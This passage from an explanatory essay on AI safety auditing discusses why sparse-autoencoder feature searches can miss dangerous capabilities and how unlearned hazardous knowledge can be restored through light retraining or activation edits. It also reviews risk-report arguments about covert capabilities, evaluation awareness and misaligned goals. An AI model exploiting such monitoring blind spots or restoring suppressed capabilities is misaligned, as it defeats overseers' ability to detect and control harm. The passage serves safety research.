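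| Direction of the anthrax feature $A$ | Active on other pathogens | Active on anthrax | Sparsity penalty on anthrax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | $P$ at 1 | $P$ at 1 and $A$ at 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $P$ at 1 | $A$ at 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

Training penalises the sum of the feature activations, so it favours the second dictionary. There, the anthrax feature carries the information that anthrax is a pathogen, and feature $P$ is silent. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern, for example with

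$$z_P = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad z_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,h_2).$$

If one pathogen passage in twenty is about anthrax, $P$ is still active on 95% of pathogen passages, so the label "pathogens" will score well. But an auditor who monitors $P$ while the model discusses anthrax will see a value of zero, and ablating $P$ there will change nothing. The model's activation still has a value of 1 along the pathogen direction, as it does for any other pathogen. A probe trained on the raw activations could therefore detect the anthrax passages that the SAE feature misses.

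An SAE can also easily miss a rare concept because representing it barely lowers the average error. Suppose that adding a feature to the dictionary would reduce the squared error by 1 whenever its concept appears. If the concept appears on one token in a thousand, the feature lowers the average error by 0.001. If it appears on one token in ten million, the reduction is ten thousand times smaller, and training will probably use the entry for a more common concept. If the concept never appears in the SAE's training text, the feature doesn't reduce the error at all. This could well happen if someone has filtered out dangerous material. A gap like this may explain why agents auditing the model with a planted objective failed with one of the SAEs.

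Lamsiyah and colleagues cite tests on artificial activations, where researchers know which directions an SAE should find. One method sets different groups of features to be active at different frequencies. It recovered all 128 directions when its settings covered the true range of frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. Another method recovered 98.4% when it kept 20 features active per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. These figures are not estimates for language models, but they show that whether a search finds nothing can depend strongly on settings unrelated to the model under study.

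An SAE doesn't fully reconstruct the activation, and the part it misses could contain whatever distinguishes a competent plan from a vague one. A shared encoder can also fail to pick the best combination of features for a particular input, even when the dictionary contains the right ones.

Even a perfect feature dictionary might have no feature for a dangerous capability. A model could break into a computer by combining its abilities to read code, plan and learn from error messages, all of which it also uses for ordinary programming. An auditor would find features for these abilities but would have no reason to be alarmed by them.

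How far an empty search should lower our confidence depends on how often the search would succeed if the capability were there. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the capability and that it lacks it. The search turns up a relevant feature in 60% of models that have the capability and in 10% of those that lack it. After an empty search, the probability that the model has it is

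$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.31.$$

That is a useful reduction, but far from a guarantee. The 60% detection rate is also an assumption, and nobody knows the rate for real capabilities. Researchers could estimate it by training several models to have a known skill and counting how often the search finds it. Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents included a simple check of this kind. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A much broader scan of roughly 481 million then found all four and no others of similar severity. Because the broader scan found the known cases, its failure to find more is some evidence that there were no others, although four cases are too few to measure its error rate.

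Direct tests also have trouble showing that a capability is absent. If a model fails all of 38 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 7.6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, it would succeed at least once in thirty independent attempts about nine times in ten, and one success may be all an attacker needs.

With the strongest models, evaluators have the opposite problem, because the tasks are too easy. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes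 misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also considered the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic. Such weaknesses are better evidence of a limit than a missing feature is, because they are failures at the kind of work in question, though a better prompt or a new model can overturn this evidence.

### Removed or only suppressed

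A developer who finds a dangerous capability may try to remove it. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but only 10% after researchers ablate a feature labelled "exploits". The feature may have held knowledge the model needs for the tasks, or it may have triggered the use of knowledge held elsewhere. In the second case, the knowledge is still in the weights, and a more detailed prompt might elicit it. Ablating a feature during a run also doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the ablation.

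*Unlearning* methods go further and change the weights, through extra training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the knowledge is really gone. They took facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The retraining could not have taught the model these other facts, because nobody could guess them from the first group. The model still recovered 88% of the accuracy it had on them before unlearning. Most of the information had evidently survived, and the unlearning had mainly made it harder to reach.

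Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed even less to restore hazardous capabilities in models that had undergone RMU, one of the leading unlearning methods at the time. Training on ten unrelated examples brought back most of these capabilities, and so did removing certain directions from the activations. Removing a direction can't add knowledge of biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only blocked its use. An intervention that restores a capability is therefore strong evidence that it was suppressed, but a failure to restore it may only mean that nobody has found the right intervention. Both studies tested methods from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may remove more.

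A small experiment from 2025 tried the same thing with SAE features. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, used DistilGPT-2, an early model with only 82 million weights. Deception here means giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one, so the study is not about misleading anyone. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and Kapelko trained SAEs on the model's activations on both sets. Each feature received the score

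$$\frac{\text{maximum activation on false statements}}{\text{average activation on true statements}},$$

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features and then trained the model on the false statements for up to five passes. The deception score dropped after every removal and was back at its starting level, or above it, within a few passes. Meanwhile the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general command of language.

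The experiment supports this claim much less strongly than the unlearning studies support theirs. Its score divides a maximum by an average, which favours rare features whether or not they relate to falsehood. A feature that reaches 5 on one statement in a hundred, true or false, and is otherwise zero scores $5/0.05 = 100$, while a feature that is always at 5 on false statements and at 2.5 on true ones scores only 2. Kapelko also uses this type of score to measure the model's deceptive ability, so the recovery is in correlations, not in a measured rate of false answers. Because removed features count as zero in later scores, removing the top scorers tends to lower the result even if the model's answers stay the same.

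The retraining is another problem. Deeb and Roger tested facts that were absent from their retraining data, whereas Kapelko retrained the model on the behaviour under study, so it may have learned again to produce false statements. Perplexity rose mainly during this retraining, which might have done the same damage without any ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that the model is small, that the definition of deception is narrow and that removing random features for comparison would have strengthened the evidence. A comparison with a model given the same training but no ablation would also help.

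One of Kapelko's failed attempts may be more useful than the main result. In this early attempt, Kapelko blocked the same numbered features in every cycle, and perplexity rose to as much as 120 after the first round of training. Kapelko infers that the training had changed the model's representations so much that the old dictionary no longer fitted them. If that is right, updating a model can make a feature's label inaccurate and a safeguard that blocks the feature ineffective. This problem is separate from self-repair, which happens within a single run.

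### A safety judgement that relied on limited capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of mid-July. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", presumably the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

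In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

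Evidence from model internals had at most an indirect role in this judgement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to rely on Anthropic's descriptions of any experiments on features and could not run their own. Any internal evidence in the report was not enough to persuade them that the models had no harmful goals. They therefore had to base their conclusion on what the models were unable to do, and a search for features supports claims of inability least.

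A judgement that risk is low because capabilities are limited holds only while they remain limited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different part of the same document, this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If evaluators run out of tasks that the strongest models fail, they will no longer be able to cite limited capabilities as a reason to think the risk is low, and will have to rely more on evidence about the models'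 goals.
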